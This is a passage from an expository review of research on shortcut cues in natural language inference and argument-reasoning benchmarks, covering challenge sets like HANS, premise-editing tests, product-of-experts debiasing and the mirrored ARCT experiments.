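McCoy and colleagues attribute the models' failures mostly to their training data, MultiNLI. Earlier work had shown that the same version of BERT does well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires distinguishing subjects from objects. Yet it scored 0 percent on subject-object swaps. They infer that BERT had the relevant information, but that training on MultiNLI gave little indication that it mattered for inference. The success of retraining supports this. Architecture also matters, since SPINN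 did somewhat better than DAM and ESIM after training on the same pairs.

In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) tested this explanation with far fewer added examples. If BERT already represents sentence structure and only has to learn to use it for inference, a few examples of one construction should improve its accuracy on others. If BERT lacks those representations, it should need separate training data for each construction.

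They took sentences from MultiNLI and swapped the subject and object, turning "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" into "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". With 1,215 such pairs added, accuracy on HANS's misleading overlap examples rose from 28 to 73 percent, and MultiNLI accuracy stayed at 84 percent. (The 28 percent is an average over 100 training runs, which is why it differs from the 16 percent for the single run in the original study.)

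Accuracy also improved on constructions that were not in the added data. On pairs like the one about the judge behind the manager, it rose from 41 to 89 percent. Scrambling the words at random did not produce this improvement. Accuracy on passives reached only 13 percent, and Min and colleagues concede that BERT's representation of passives may be inadequate. But for most of the other overlap constructions, their results suggest that the errors came from the training data.

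What caused the shortcut matters less for judging the benchmark than for judging the models. The examples missing from MultiNLI's training set are also missing from its test set, so the score could not reveal the shortcut, whatever its cause.

### Equal scores and different rules

The retrained models had different training data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) showed in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* that models can differ almost as much when trained on the same data. They trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the final classification layer.

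On MultiNLI's development set, all 100 runs scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93 percent of the examples. On HANS's misleading overlap examples, the 100 runs scored between 5 and 55 percent.

| Misleading overlap examples | Lowest run (%) | Average (%) | Highest run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Prepositional phrase ("the judge behind the manager") | 4 | 41 | 76 |
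| Relative clause ("the banker who the tourists saw") | 9 | 33 | 67 |
| Conjunction ("the presidents and the tourists") | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| Passive | 0 | 1 | 4 |

McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that many different settings of the network's weights fit the training data about equally well, so small chance differences determine which one training reaches. Later work by Juneja and colleagues, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports this. They found that runs with high and low scores on these examples occupy separate regions of the space of possible weights, with higher training error between the regions.

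This complicates conclusions about particular models, since a researcher who trains each one only once could easily mistake luck for a better design. The evidence about the benchmark is stronger, because models that scored within 1.2 points of each other on MultiNLI treated subject-object swaps in very different ways.

Some of the spread on HANS comes from how its developers built it. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, split the variance of a model's accuracy between runs into two parts. Let *Cᵢ* be 1 if a run gets example *i* right and 0 if it doesn't. For *N* examples,

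Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

where the second sum is over all pairs of different examples. The first part comes from the instability of individual answers, and the second from answers that change together. Over ten runs of BERT, the standard deviation on the whole of HANS was 1.51 points. Without the second part, it would have been 0.10. Examples from one template are nearly alike, so a run tends to get most of them right or most of them wrong.

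The standard deviation of a score shrinks with the square root of the number of independent examples. A standard deviation of 1.51 instead of 0.10 means that HANS's 30,000 examples give about as steady a score as 30,000 × (0.10/1.51)², or roughly 130, independent ones. The differences between runs are real, but they reflect how each run handles a few constructions, and the size of HANS makes the scores look more precise than they are.

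### Replaced words and added phrases

*Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) describes a challenge set built from premises in SNLI's training data. Each hypothesis was made by replacing one word or short phrase in a premise. For example, "The man is holding a saxophone" contradicts "The man is holding an electric guitar". Every replacement word also appears in SNLI's training data, and workers checked the labels.

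Glockner and colleagues estimate human accuracy on the new pairs at 94.1 percent, compared with 87.7 percent on SNLI. Models trained on SNLI did much worse on the new pairs than on SNLI. DAM's accuracy fell from 84.7 to 51.9 percent, ESIM's from 87.9 to 65.6, and a third network's from 86.0 to 62.2. A simple program that looked up the two words in WordNet, a database of word relations, scored 85.8 percent.

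These totals can mislead because 87 percent of the pairs are contradictions, so always answering "contradiction" would have beaten every system, including the WordNet program. Accuracy by type of word is more informative. ESIM was right on 99.7 percent of the pairs with synonyms, which are entailments, but on only 21 percent of those with ordinal numbers ("fifth" and "16th") and 3 percent of those with planets. This pattern is what to expect from a model that treats near-identical sentences as entailments unless it has learned that the particular words that differ change the answer.

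ESIM could learn such exceptions. Its accuracy was 40 percent on word pairs that had never appeared across the two sentences of a contradiction in the training data, and 91 percent on pairs that had appeared that way five to nine times.

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018), Naik, Ravichander and colleagues read 100 mistakes that a strong MultiNLI system made on the matched development data. They attributed 29 percent to word overlap and 13 percent to negation, then wrote programs to produce many examples of each problem. To reduce overlap without changing the label, they added "and true is true" to every hypothesis in the development set. To test negation, they added "and false is not true".

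The system's accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 47.2 percent with the first phrase and 39.5 percent with the second. It scored 15.1 percent on a separate set made by replacing a word in the premise with its opposite, as in "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story". All six systems that Naik and colleagues tested did worse on every stress test than on MultiNLI.

In the negation tests, adding a phrase containing "not" led systems to give more false "neutral" answers, rather than the false contradictions expected if they used "not" as a shortcut to contradiction. Naik and colleagues conclude that the extra words mattered more because they reduced overlap than because they introduced a negation. A low score on a challenge set designed around a cue does not establish that the cue caused the errors.

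In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) trained MultiNLI models further on a small number of examples from the stress tests. About 100 examples closed over 90 percent of ESIM's performance gap on the overlap and negation tests, with little loss on MultiNLI. They see this as a sign that those tests expose gaps in MultiNLI rather than a deeper inability of the models.

But the models may only have learned to ignore one phrase. When Naik and colleagues trained a simple network on examples with "and false is not true", its accuracy on the test with that phrase rose from 51.4 to 68.9 percent. Its accuracy was 49.0 percent when the test used "green is not red" instead.

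Liu and colleagues also found cues in the numerical reasoning stress test, which has hypotheses such as "Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement". About 35 percent of the hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95 percent of those are neutral. Three simple rules score over 80 percent on the test. After ESIM trained on 100 of the test's examples, the gap disappeared, but accuracy on MultiNLI dropped substantially.

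### The objection that the examples are artificial

Templates can produce sentences that few people would write, such as "The judge by the actor stopped the banker". *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* notes that templates give researchers more control but make the language less natural, and that whether a system should do well on specially chosen cases may depend on one's goals.

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) accept expert-written examples for diagnosing specific failures but oppose using them as general benchmarks. Experts tend to write about the phenomena they already study, which may not be the ones that matter most in ordinary text. Bowman and Dahl also criticize test sets of examples that a chosen model got wrong.

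That criticism applies to adversarially collected data such as ANLI, but much less to HANS. McCoy and colleagues derived the heuristics from patterns in MultiNLI and generated the examples from templates, without selecting the ones that a model got wrong. The heuristics give the right answer on half of the examples. Bowman (2021) warns in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that researchers often cite the failures of old models as if they applied to new ones. This warning does apply to HANS, because its 2019 results are evidence about MultiNLI and the models of that time.

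There is also evidence from ordinary examples, since the mistakes that Naik and colleagues attributed to word overlap came from MultiNLI itself. McCoy, Min and Linzen found 526 development examples that all 100 of their BERT runs got wrong, and some of these have high word overlap but are not entailments. In one, from a novel, a man leaves his mare Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud from his uncle, and the hypothesis swaps the two animals. This resembles a subject-object swap, although both animals are grammatical objects.

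Such pairs are also rare in MultiNLI partly because of how workers wrote it. Someone who needs an entailed sentence can shorten the premise, but someone who needs a contradiction has little reason to reuse all of the premise's words. Their rarity is therefore poor evidence that the construction is unimportant. Claims that the benchmark tested understanding applied to sentences like "The doctor visited the lawyer" as much as to any others.

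The objection does hold against using HANS to estimate how much of a MultiNLI score came from shortcuts. HANS makes a model choose between relying on word overlap and relying on sentence structure, a choice that MultiNLI examples seldom require. BERT could have applied the overlap heuristic to every HANS example and still have compared the sentences properly in most of MultiNLI, where less than 1 percent of the training pairs have complete overlap.

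## Tests of whether models that see everything rely on the cues

The accuracy of a hypothesis-only baseline shows that a full-input model could get much of its score from the hypotheses, but not that any full-input model does. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) compares this to teaching a person from examples that make cheating possible. If the teacher hides the context, the person has to cheat to answer, but a person who has the context may still learn to do the task properly.

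In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) reject deleting the premise at test time as a check, because a full-input model was not trained on hypotheses alone. A better test keeps a premise but changes its content.

### Editing the premise

Srikanth and Rudinger first trained RoBERTa on SNLI, where it scored 70 percent with the hypothesis alone and 91 percent with both sentences. The full-input version must therefore use the premise at least some of the time. But on most of the pairs that the hypothesis-only version gets right, the cues and the premise lead to the same answer, so accuracy cannot show which of them the full-input version used.

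To separate the two, Srikanth and Rudinger selected SNLI test pairs labelled correctly by either the hypothesis-only model or fastText, a bag-of-words model with access to both sentences. One author rewrote each premise, but not the hypothesis, so that a different label became correct. The other then labelled the new pair without seeing the old or the intended label. Their agreement was 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

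In one pair, the premise describes a little girl walking an ox in a lush green field, and the hypothesis, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", contradicts it. In the edited premise, the girl sits on an ox carrying her through the Sahara, so the same hypothesis now follows.

The table gives the full-input model's accuracy on the edited pairs, in percent. Each figure comes from 50 pairs.

| Original label | Now entailment | Now neutral | Now contradiction |
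|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76 | 76 |
| Neutral | 42 | – | 78 |
| Contradiction | 90 | 78 | – |

A model that always repeated the hypothesis-only model's answer would be wrong on every edited pair for which that answer had originally been right. RoBERTa averaged 73 percent, so it did not simply ignore the premises. It could overcome even strong cues, since it was right on 90 percent of the pairs that changed from contradiction to entailment.

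Srikanth and Rudinger describe accuracy as "consistently" above 70 percent, but it was only 42 percent on neutral pairs that became entailments. With 50 pairs, the standard error of that figure is about 7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. RoBERTa still answered "neutral" on many of these pairs. Neutral hypotheses in SNLI tend to add a purpose or some other detail, and the edited premise has to supply that detail for the hypothesis to follow. RoBERTa may have relied on the cue or missed the inference. The reported accuracies are also the best of five training runs, so a typical run may have done worse.

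The bag-of-words model scored 16 percent on the edited SNLI pairs, which confirms that simple word features do not solve them. The score is low partly because of how the pairs were selected. Many were included because this model had labelled the original versions correctly, and the edits changed the correct label, so the model was wrong whenever it repeated its old answer.

The second half of the experiment used 300 examples of a related task, defeasible inference. A system reads a premise, a neutral hypothesis and a further sentence, and decides whether the further sentence makes the hypothesis more or less likely. RoBERTa scored 65 percent from the further sentence alone and 82 percent with all three. When Srikanth and Rudinger edited the hypothesis to reverse the answer, RoBERTa still scored about 75 percent.

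The fall from 91 to 73 percent on SNLI may be partly due to cues. How much is hard to tell, because the study has no control group of premises that the authors edited without changing the label. Some of the fall may instead come from unfamiliar wording in the new premises.

### Ordinary pairs with misleading cues

Unedited test pairs avoid that problem. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) searched SNLI's training hypotheses for patterns of up to three words, with gaps allowed between them. They kept the patterns that occurred in at least 50 examples, more than 80 percent of which had the same label. For instance, 85 percent of the examples containing "video games" are labeled contradiction. They then found 1,760 test pairs in which every such pattern points to the right label and 327 in which every such pattern points to a wrong one.

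| Model | SNLI, all (%) | Patterns agree with the label (%) | Patterns oppose the label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 84.5 | 97.2 | 58.9 |
| ESIM | 87.6 | 97.7 | 68.2 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 98.2 | 71.2 |
| RoBERTa | 91.7 | 98.9 | 75.8 |

RoBERTa's 75.8 percent is close to its average of 73 percent on the edited premises, although the two studies chose their pairs differently. Both results suggest that RoBERTa usually follows the premise when the cues are misleading, but makes more mistakes than it otherwise would. As with the Hard subset, some of the 327 pairs may simply have doubtful labels.

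Liu and colleagues also tested whether the patterns cause the difference. They removed every training pair containing a pattern that appeared with one label more than 70 percent of the time, which left 44 percent of the data. ESIM trained on the remainder scored 88.2 percent where the patterns agree with the label and 68.8 percent where they oppose it. When the same number of pairs was removed at random, the scores were 97.2 and 64.2 percent. Learning from the patterns had raised ESIM's score by 9 points where they agree with the label and lowered it by nearly 5 where they oppose it. This is direct evidence that a full-input model relies on cues, although the remaining 19-point gap must come from weaker cues or other causes.

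### Swapping in an unrelated premise

Editing premises by hand is slow, so Elazar and colleagues automated the idea:

1. Run a full-input model on a dataset and keep the examples that it labels entailment or contradiction.
2. Replace each premise with one from another example, chosen at random.
3. Count how often the model's answer changes.

An unrelated premise should almost always make the hypothesis neutral. "The dog barked", for example, doesn't tell a reader whether "The other men were shuffled around" is true. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 of the new pairs for each dataset and found that on MultiNLI the label should change in all 50. They replaced the premise of each example five times and called the percentage of answers that changed the model's attentiveness.

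The table gives some of the results for MultiNLI and for RTE, a small dataset with only two labels, entailment and non-entailment.

| Model | Accuracy on MultiNLI (%) | Answers that changed, MultiNLI (%) | Answers that changed, RTE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 83.5 | 74.6 | 99.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.1 | 69.8 | 100.0 |
| DeBERTa-large | 91.3 | 68.6 | 100.0 |
| T5-large | 89.3 | 71.5 | 100.0 |
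| Flan-T5-large | 90.4 | 77.1 | 100.0 |

DeBERTa-large had the highest MultiNLI accuracy of these models, yet it kept its answer for 31 percent of the examples when the premise was unrelated to the hypothesis. Across all twelve models, attentiveness on MultiNLI ranged from 47 to 82 percent. The model with the lowest figure was only 61 percent accurate and had barely learned the task. On RTE, attentiveness was never below 97 percent.

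Elazar and colleagues conclude that whether models rely on only part of the input depends on the task and the data. Across ten datasets in four tasks, models were usually attentive where a partial-input baseline did less than 10 points better than always giving the most common answer. But a strong baseline did not predict that models would be inattentive. Reading comprehension models changed their answers over 95 percent of the time, even though partial-input baselines did very well on the same datasets.

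The contrast between MultiNLI and RTE is less clear than it looks from the numbers. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model relying on word overlap would do well on their test, because a random premise shares few words with the hypothesis. On RTE, the test includes only examples that the model first labelled as entailments, and low overlap should lead such a model to change those labels. MultiNLI's examples also include contradictions, and low overlap gives the model no reason to change those.

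MultiNLI's training data also contains no unrelated pairs, since workers wrote each hypothesis in response to its premise. A model trained on it might compare related sentences properly and rely on cues only when the premise doesn't help. When Elazar and colleagues added randomly paired sentences labeled "neutral" to T5-large's training data, attentiveness rose from 71.5 to 99.7 percent, and accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 89.3 percent. The model could evidently learn that unrelated sentences are neutral once its training data included examples of them.

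This study and Srikanth and Rudinger's have no NLI dataset in common, so they do not contradict each other. Elazar and colleagues left out SNLI after finding that "neutral" was the right label for only 70 percent of its sentences when paired at random. SNLI's annotators assumed that both sentences describe the same scene wherever possible, so a sentence about a man pointing at a chalkboard contradicts one about a person walking over rough terrain.

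Elazar and colleagues also tested a 2022 version of GPT-3, putting worked examples in its prompt instead of training it further. With no examples, its MultiNLI accuracy was 53.7 percent and it changed 92.9 percent of its answers. With nine examples, its accuracy rose to 77.4 percent, but it paid less attention to the premise, changing 62.0 percent of its answers. They suggest that the model may have memorized MultiNLI's labels before the test. Alternatively, the worked examples, like the training data, may have led it to expect related sentences.

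### Small revisions and shuffled words

For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Artzi and colleagues asked experts on ten datasets to make small changes to test examples, usually ones that changed the right answer. A model that understands the task should change its answers accordingly, but performance was up to 25 percent lower on the new examples than on the originals. The ten datasets didn't include SNLI or MultiNLI, so the result is better evidence that the method works than that NLI models rely on the cues.

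Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton applied a similar idea to SNLI in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020). Crowdworkers received existing pairs and edited either the premise or the hypothesis to fit a new label, changing as little as possible. Models trained on the original pairs did poorly on the revised ones. Models trained on the revised pairs also did poorly on the originals, which suggests that the revised pairs have patterns of their own. Models trained on the combined data did well on both sets.

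In *UnNatural Language Inference* (2021), Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the words of NLI examples. For 98.7 percent of the MultiNLI examples, the model labeled at least one shuffled version correctly. This number is less striking than it looks, because someone who guessed independently among the three labels for ten shuffled versions would be right at least once with a probability of 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or about 98 percent. The more informative finding is that models often gave a pair the same label before and after shuffling. This is evidence that they can label pairs without using sentence structure, as the HANS results also suggest, but a model that ignores word order can still compare the words of the premise with those of the hypothesis.

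Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, use the dispute over NLI models as an example of a question that behavioural tests often cannot settle. They propose examining the mechanisms inside a model instead, but by their own assessment, none of four common families of methods for doing this yet produces claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A more practical approach is to change the training so that the cues no longer help the model, and measure how the scores change.

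### Product of experts

The best-known method of this kind is the product of experts. It combines two models during training, one that knows only the cues and one that sees everything. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, describe a version with two stages, which for hypothesis cues works as follows:

1. Train a cue model on the hypotheses alone, then freeze it.
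2. For each training pair, have the cue model and the main model each assign a probability to every label.
3. Multiply the two probabilities for each label and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. Measure the error of this combined prediction, and adjust only the main model to reduce it.
5. After training, discard the cue model and test the main model by itself.

If *b* stands for the cue model's probabilities and *p* for the main model's, the combined probability of label *k* is

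q(k) = p(k) × b(k) / Σⱼ p(j) × b(j)

where the sum is over the three labels. Suppose a hypothesis contains "nobody" and the right label is contradiction. The cue model is already confident, and the main model is still unsure:

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue model, *b* | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Main model, *p* | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Product | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.360 |
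| Combined, *q* | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.92 |

In ordinary training, the push to raise the main model's score for the right label is proportional to 1 − *p*, which is 0.60 here. With the product, it is proportional to 1 − *q*, which is only 0.08. Because the cue model already predicts the label, training does little to teach the main model that "nobody" signals contradiction.

If the right label were entailment instead, the push would increase from 0.70 to 0.96. Pairs with misleading cues therefore have more influence. When the hypothesis contains no cue, the cue model gives each label one third, so taking the product changes nothing.

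Probability theory justifies the method if the cue and the rest of the example are independent once the label is known. Clark and colleagues warn that this assumption is often too strong. In one of their experiments, another feature of the input revealed when the cue was unreliable. The main model then learned to give too little probability to the label the cue suggested, an average of 22.5 percent when an unbiased model would have given it about 33 percent.

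They also planted a cue in MultiNLI to measure its effect. They began each hypothesis with a code that matched the label 80 percent of the time, and trained a network similar to ESIM. The code kept this association in one test set and was random in another.

| Training | Code predicts the label (%) | Code is random (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.5 | 69.4 |
| Product of experts | 81.3 | 76.3 |
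| Ordinary, with random codes in the training data | 78.9 | 78.9 |

The planted cue raised the network's score on matching test data from 78.9 to 86.5 percent but lowered its accuracy without the cue to 69.4 percent. A benchmark with a cue in both its training and test data can thus give a higher score to a network that has become worse at the task. The product of experts recovered most of the lost accuracy, but its score on the matching test fell.

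### Results on SNLI and MultiNLI

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) trained the cue model and the main model at the same time in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*. They also tried a simpler method, debiased focal loss, which multiplies each example's error by (1 − *b*)², where *b* is the probability the cue model gives the right label. If the cue model gives the right label a probability of 90 percent, the example has a hundredth of its usual weight.

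The table shows their results on SNLI. The Easy figures are estimates from the other two columns, assuming Easy pairs make up 67 percent of the test set.

| Model | Training | All (%) | Hard (%) | Easy, estimated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | Ordinary | 84.2 | 68.9 | 92 |
| InferSent | Product of experts | 80.4 | 73.7 | 84 |
| InferSent | Debiased focal loss | 73.5 | 73.1 | 74 |
| BERT | Ordinary | 90.5 | 80.5 | 95 |
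| BERT | Product of experts | 90.1 | 82.2 | 94 |
| BERT | Debiased focal loss | 89.6 | 83.0 | 93 |

With debiased focal loss, InferSent was about equally accurate on Easy and Hard pairs, and its overall accuracy fell by almost 11 points. Clark and colleagues note that such methods reduce the amount of useful training data, because the model learns little from any example that the cue model can solve. Some of the drop may come from this, so the 11 points may overstate how much of InferSent's score came from cues.

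BERT lost only 1 point overall, which suggests that it depended less on the cues than InferSent did. But it still scored about 10 points lower on Hard pairs than on Easy ones. Either the method did not remove all of BERT's reliance on the cues, or the Hard pairs are more difficult for other reasons.

On MultiNLI's mismatched test set, the product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on Hard pairs from 75.8 to 76.8 percent and left its overall accuracy at 83.5 percent. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) reports larger gains on Hard pairs from combining the product of experts with generated training data that contains fewer cues.

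These methods work only against the cues that the cue model captures. After Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT to discount hypothesis cues, its accuracy on HANS was 60.4 percent, slightly below the 61.9 percent after ordinary training. When the cue model measured word overlap instead, accuracy on HANS rose to 66.3 percent, but the gain on MultiNLI's Hard pairs shrank from 1.7 points to 0.4. Using both cue models together improved both scores. Clark and colleagues' product of experts similarly raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62.4 to 67.9 percent, but lowered its accuracy on MultiNLI by 1.3 points.

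### Removing cues from the representation

Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, started from a different idea. An ordinary model predicts the label from the premise and hypothesis. If a model instead had to predict the premise from the hypothesis and the label, it could not succeed with hypothesis cues alone. Predicting whole sentences is too difficult, but Bayes' rule rewrites the goal in terms of labels:

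log p(premise | label, hypothesis) = log p(label | premise, hypothesis) − log p(label | hypothesis) + log p(premise | hypothesis)

Belinkov and colleagues treat the last term as a constant, which leaves the goal of making the label easy to predict from both sentences and hard to predict from the hypothesis alone. They use two classifiers that share a hypothesis encoder. The first takes both sentences as input and trains normally. The second takes only the encoded hypothesis and learns to predict the label from it. The method is adversarial because the shared encoder receives the opposite adjustment, which makes the second classifier's task harder.

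A toy language illustrates the adversarial method. In this language, a premise entails a hypothesis if both start with the same letter. In the training data, every entailed hypothesis also ended in "c". An ordinary network learned to rely on the "c" and scored 50 percent, no better than guessing, on test data without it. With strong enough settings, the adversarial version scored 100 percent.

The improvements were much smaller on real data. Belinkov and colleagues trained ordinary and adversarial versions of InferSent on SNLI and tested both on twelve other datasets. The adversarial version did better on nine, usually by less than 2 points. The largest gain was on SPR, from 52.5 to 59.0 percent, which is still below the 65 percent from always choosing SPR's most common label. Accuracy on SNLI fell by an average of 1.1 points.

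On SNLI's Hard subset, where a model that doesn't rely on cues should have an advantage, accuracy fell from 68.0 to 66.3 percent. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that the subset may still contain cues. Another explanation, from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, is that the method removes information the model needs. An encoder that hides a word such as "not" from one classifier may also hide it from the other. The product of experts avoids this problem because it changes how much the model learns from each example instead of removing information from the encoding.

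### What a small change in accuracy means

BERT lost only 0.4 points on SNLI under the product of experts because two larger changes partly offset each other. By the estimates above, it got about 90 fewer Easy pairs right and about 50 more Hard ones, for a net loss of about 40 out of 9,824. The small total therefore does not show that cues hardly mattered. The loss is also close to the standard error of a single SNLI score near 90 percent, which is about 0.3 points.

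A small drop in score shows that a model can do nearly as well with less help from the cues that the training discounts, but not how much the original model used those cues or whether the new model still uses them.

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) compared ordinary and debiased training of ELECTRA-small on SNLI. The debiased model scored 89.1 percent and the ordinary one 89.3 percent, a difference of about 20 test pairs. On 150 test pairs with both negation and high word overlap, accuracy rose from 78.9 to 82.7 percent with debiasing, but that is only about six pairs.

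The study gave each training example less weight the more confident the cue model was, whether or not the cue model was right. A pair in which "nobody" misleadingly suggests contradiction therefore counted for less, although such pairs are the best evidence against the shortcut. Despite its title, the study did not use a product of experts, which would have multiplied the two models' predictions and given these pairs more weight.

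The study's main evidence of reduced reliance is that the debiased model agreed with the hypothesis-only model on 45.0 percent of test pairs, down from 49.9 percent. The paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as both 57.7 and 45.8 percent, but only the lower figure is compatible with this result. If the hypothesis-only model were right on 57.7 percent of pairs and the debiased model on 89.1 percent, both would be right, and so agree, on at least 46.8 percent. With the lower figure, even a model that made no mistakes would agree with the hypothesis-only model on 45.8 percent of pairs, because the hypothesis-only model is right that often. Counting only shared errors would better measure how far the debiased model relies on the hypothesis-only model's cues.

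## The same tests applied to other language benchmarks

Many language benchmarks have answers that are supposed to depend on several pieces of text. As with NLI, researchers can remove one piece, count how often words appear with each answer, or write examples on which a shortcut fails. They have found similar flaws in tests of argument, storytelling, reading and fact-checking. The clearest case is a small benchmark about arguments, because its design allowed researchers to cancel out a class of cues at once.

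### The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task

People usually leave part of an argument unsaid. Someone who says "It is raining, so you should take an umbrella" assumes that getting wet is bad. The claim is "you should take an umbrella", the reason is "it is raining", and the unstated assumption is called the warrant. An alternative warrant, such as "it is good to get wet", would make the same reason support the opposite claim.

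The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task (ARCT) gives a system a claim, a reason and two possible warrants, and asks which warrant supports the claim. One example, slightly reworded here, is about Google:

- Claim: Google is not a harmful monopoly.
- Reason: Nobody has to use Google.
- Warrant: Other search engines do not redirect their users to Google.
- Alternative: All other search engines redirect their users to Google.

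*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2018) took its arguments from readers' comments on the *New York Times* website. Crowdworkers first wrote the alternative warrant, then changed it as little as possible to produce a warrant for the original claim. The dataset has 1,970 examples, with 1,210 for training and 444 for testing. The 173 people surveyed averaged 79.8 percent on the task, and those with extensive training in reasoning averaged 90.9 percent.

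A 2018 contest tested systems on the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. According to the ranking in *Reproduction and Revival of the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Rodrigues, Branco and colleagues, 2020), the winner scored 71.2 percent, the next two systems 60.6 and 60.4 percent, and the other 18 at most 59.0 percent. Guessing scores about 50 percent. The organizers wrote in *SemEval-2018 Task 12* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2018) that the results "reveal the complexity of the task" and that systems would need outside knowledge to do well.

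Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, trained BERT on the task 20 times. The best run scored 77.0 percent, within three points of the average person. The median was 71.2 percent, about the same as the contest winner's score, and five runs failed to learn the task at all. Niven and Kao still found these results surprising, because the Google example requires knowing what a monopoly is and how redirecting affects people's choices, and the dataset doesn't supply that knowledge.

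They looked for words that gave the answer away. A word can help a system choose only if it appears in one warrant and not the other. If *a* of the *n* examples meet this condition, then

coverage = a / n

productivity = (examples among the *a* where the warrant with the word is correct) / a

Coverage measures how often a cue is available, and productivity measures how often it is right when it is available. With two warrants to choose from, any productivity above 50 percent is useful. The strongest single word was "not", with a coverage of 64 percent and a productivity of 61 percent. A system that chose the warrant with "not" when only one warrant contained it, and guessed otherwise, would score 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 57 percent, overall.

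But "not" alone cannot explain BERT's result. Its productivity on the test set was only 52 percent, so the same rule would score about 51.5 percent there. Niven and Kao found many weaker cues, including "is", "do", "are" and "cannot". They also found that BERT relied on "not" less than simpler models did, apparently because it had learned when to use other cues instead.

To measure the combined effect of the cues, they retrained BERT with parts of each example missing.

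| Input | Best run (%) | Median run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Warrants only | 71.2 | 67.5 |
| Reason and warrants | 75.0 | 57.4 |
| Claim and warrants | 73.2 | 50.3 |
| Everything | 77.0 | 71.2 |

Niven and Kao argue that the warrants account for 71 points, the reason adds four and the claim adds two, for the full 77. This arithmetic is weak, because separate gains need not add up and the medians show no such pattern. But the warrants-only result is striking by itself. Each warrant is correct for one of two opposite claims, so a system that isn't given the claim has no argument to complete and could at best guess which assumption a newspaper reader is more likely to hold.

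### Mirroring the examples

Because the task is symmetric, Niven and Kao could build a stronger test. They copied each example, kept the reason, negated the claim, and swapped the correct and incorrect warrants.

| | Original | Mirrored copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Google is not a harmful monopoly | Google is a harmful monopoly |
| Correct warrant | Other search engines do not redirect their users to Google | All other search engines redirect their users to Google |
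| Incorrect warrant | All other search engines redirect their users to Google | Other search engines do not redirect their users to Google |

A system that ignores the claim gives the same answer to both copies, so it gets exactly one right. When Niven and Kao trained BERT on the original examples and tested it on the mirrored set, its best run scored 53.3 percent and its average was 50.4 percent. They concluded that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension."

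That is a fair description of what BERT learned from the original training data, but it doesn't establish that BERT couldn't learn more. Niven and Kao mention that training on mirrored examples raised its accuracy above chance, which they attribute to cues that link claims with warrants.

The contest systems also did badly on the mirrored set. Rodrigues and colleagues managed to reproduce six of them, and the winner's score fell from 71.4 percent in their rerun to 50.0 percent. The other five scored between 46.6 and 55.5 percent. The best of the six was an entry by Niven and Kao themselves, a network first trained on MultiNLI.

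The original experiments had already shown signs of the problem. Habernal and colleagues tested a simple language model that read only the two warrants and chose the less probable one. It scored 61.7 percent on the development set but only 50.0 percent on the test set. When they added mirrored examples to the training data, their neural networks did no better than guessing, which they took as further evidence that looking at words could not solve the task. But the networks may have failed because the mirrored examples removed the cues they depended on.

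Rodrigues and colleagues report that the organizers knew about the negation cues and had described a way to remove them, but did not apply it. Most scores were below 60 percent, so there seemed to be little reason for concern. The test looked hard because most of the contest systems were too weak to make much use of the cues already in the data.

### Later models on the mirrored version

Later models did better. *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested models without training them on the task, by checking which warrant made the text of the whole argument more probable. On the mirrored set, BERT-large scored 51.7 percent and RoBERTa-large 59.9 percent. These models could not have learned the dataset's cues, so RoBERTa's small lead over guessing probably came from something it had learned from ordinary text.

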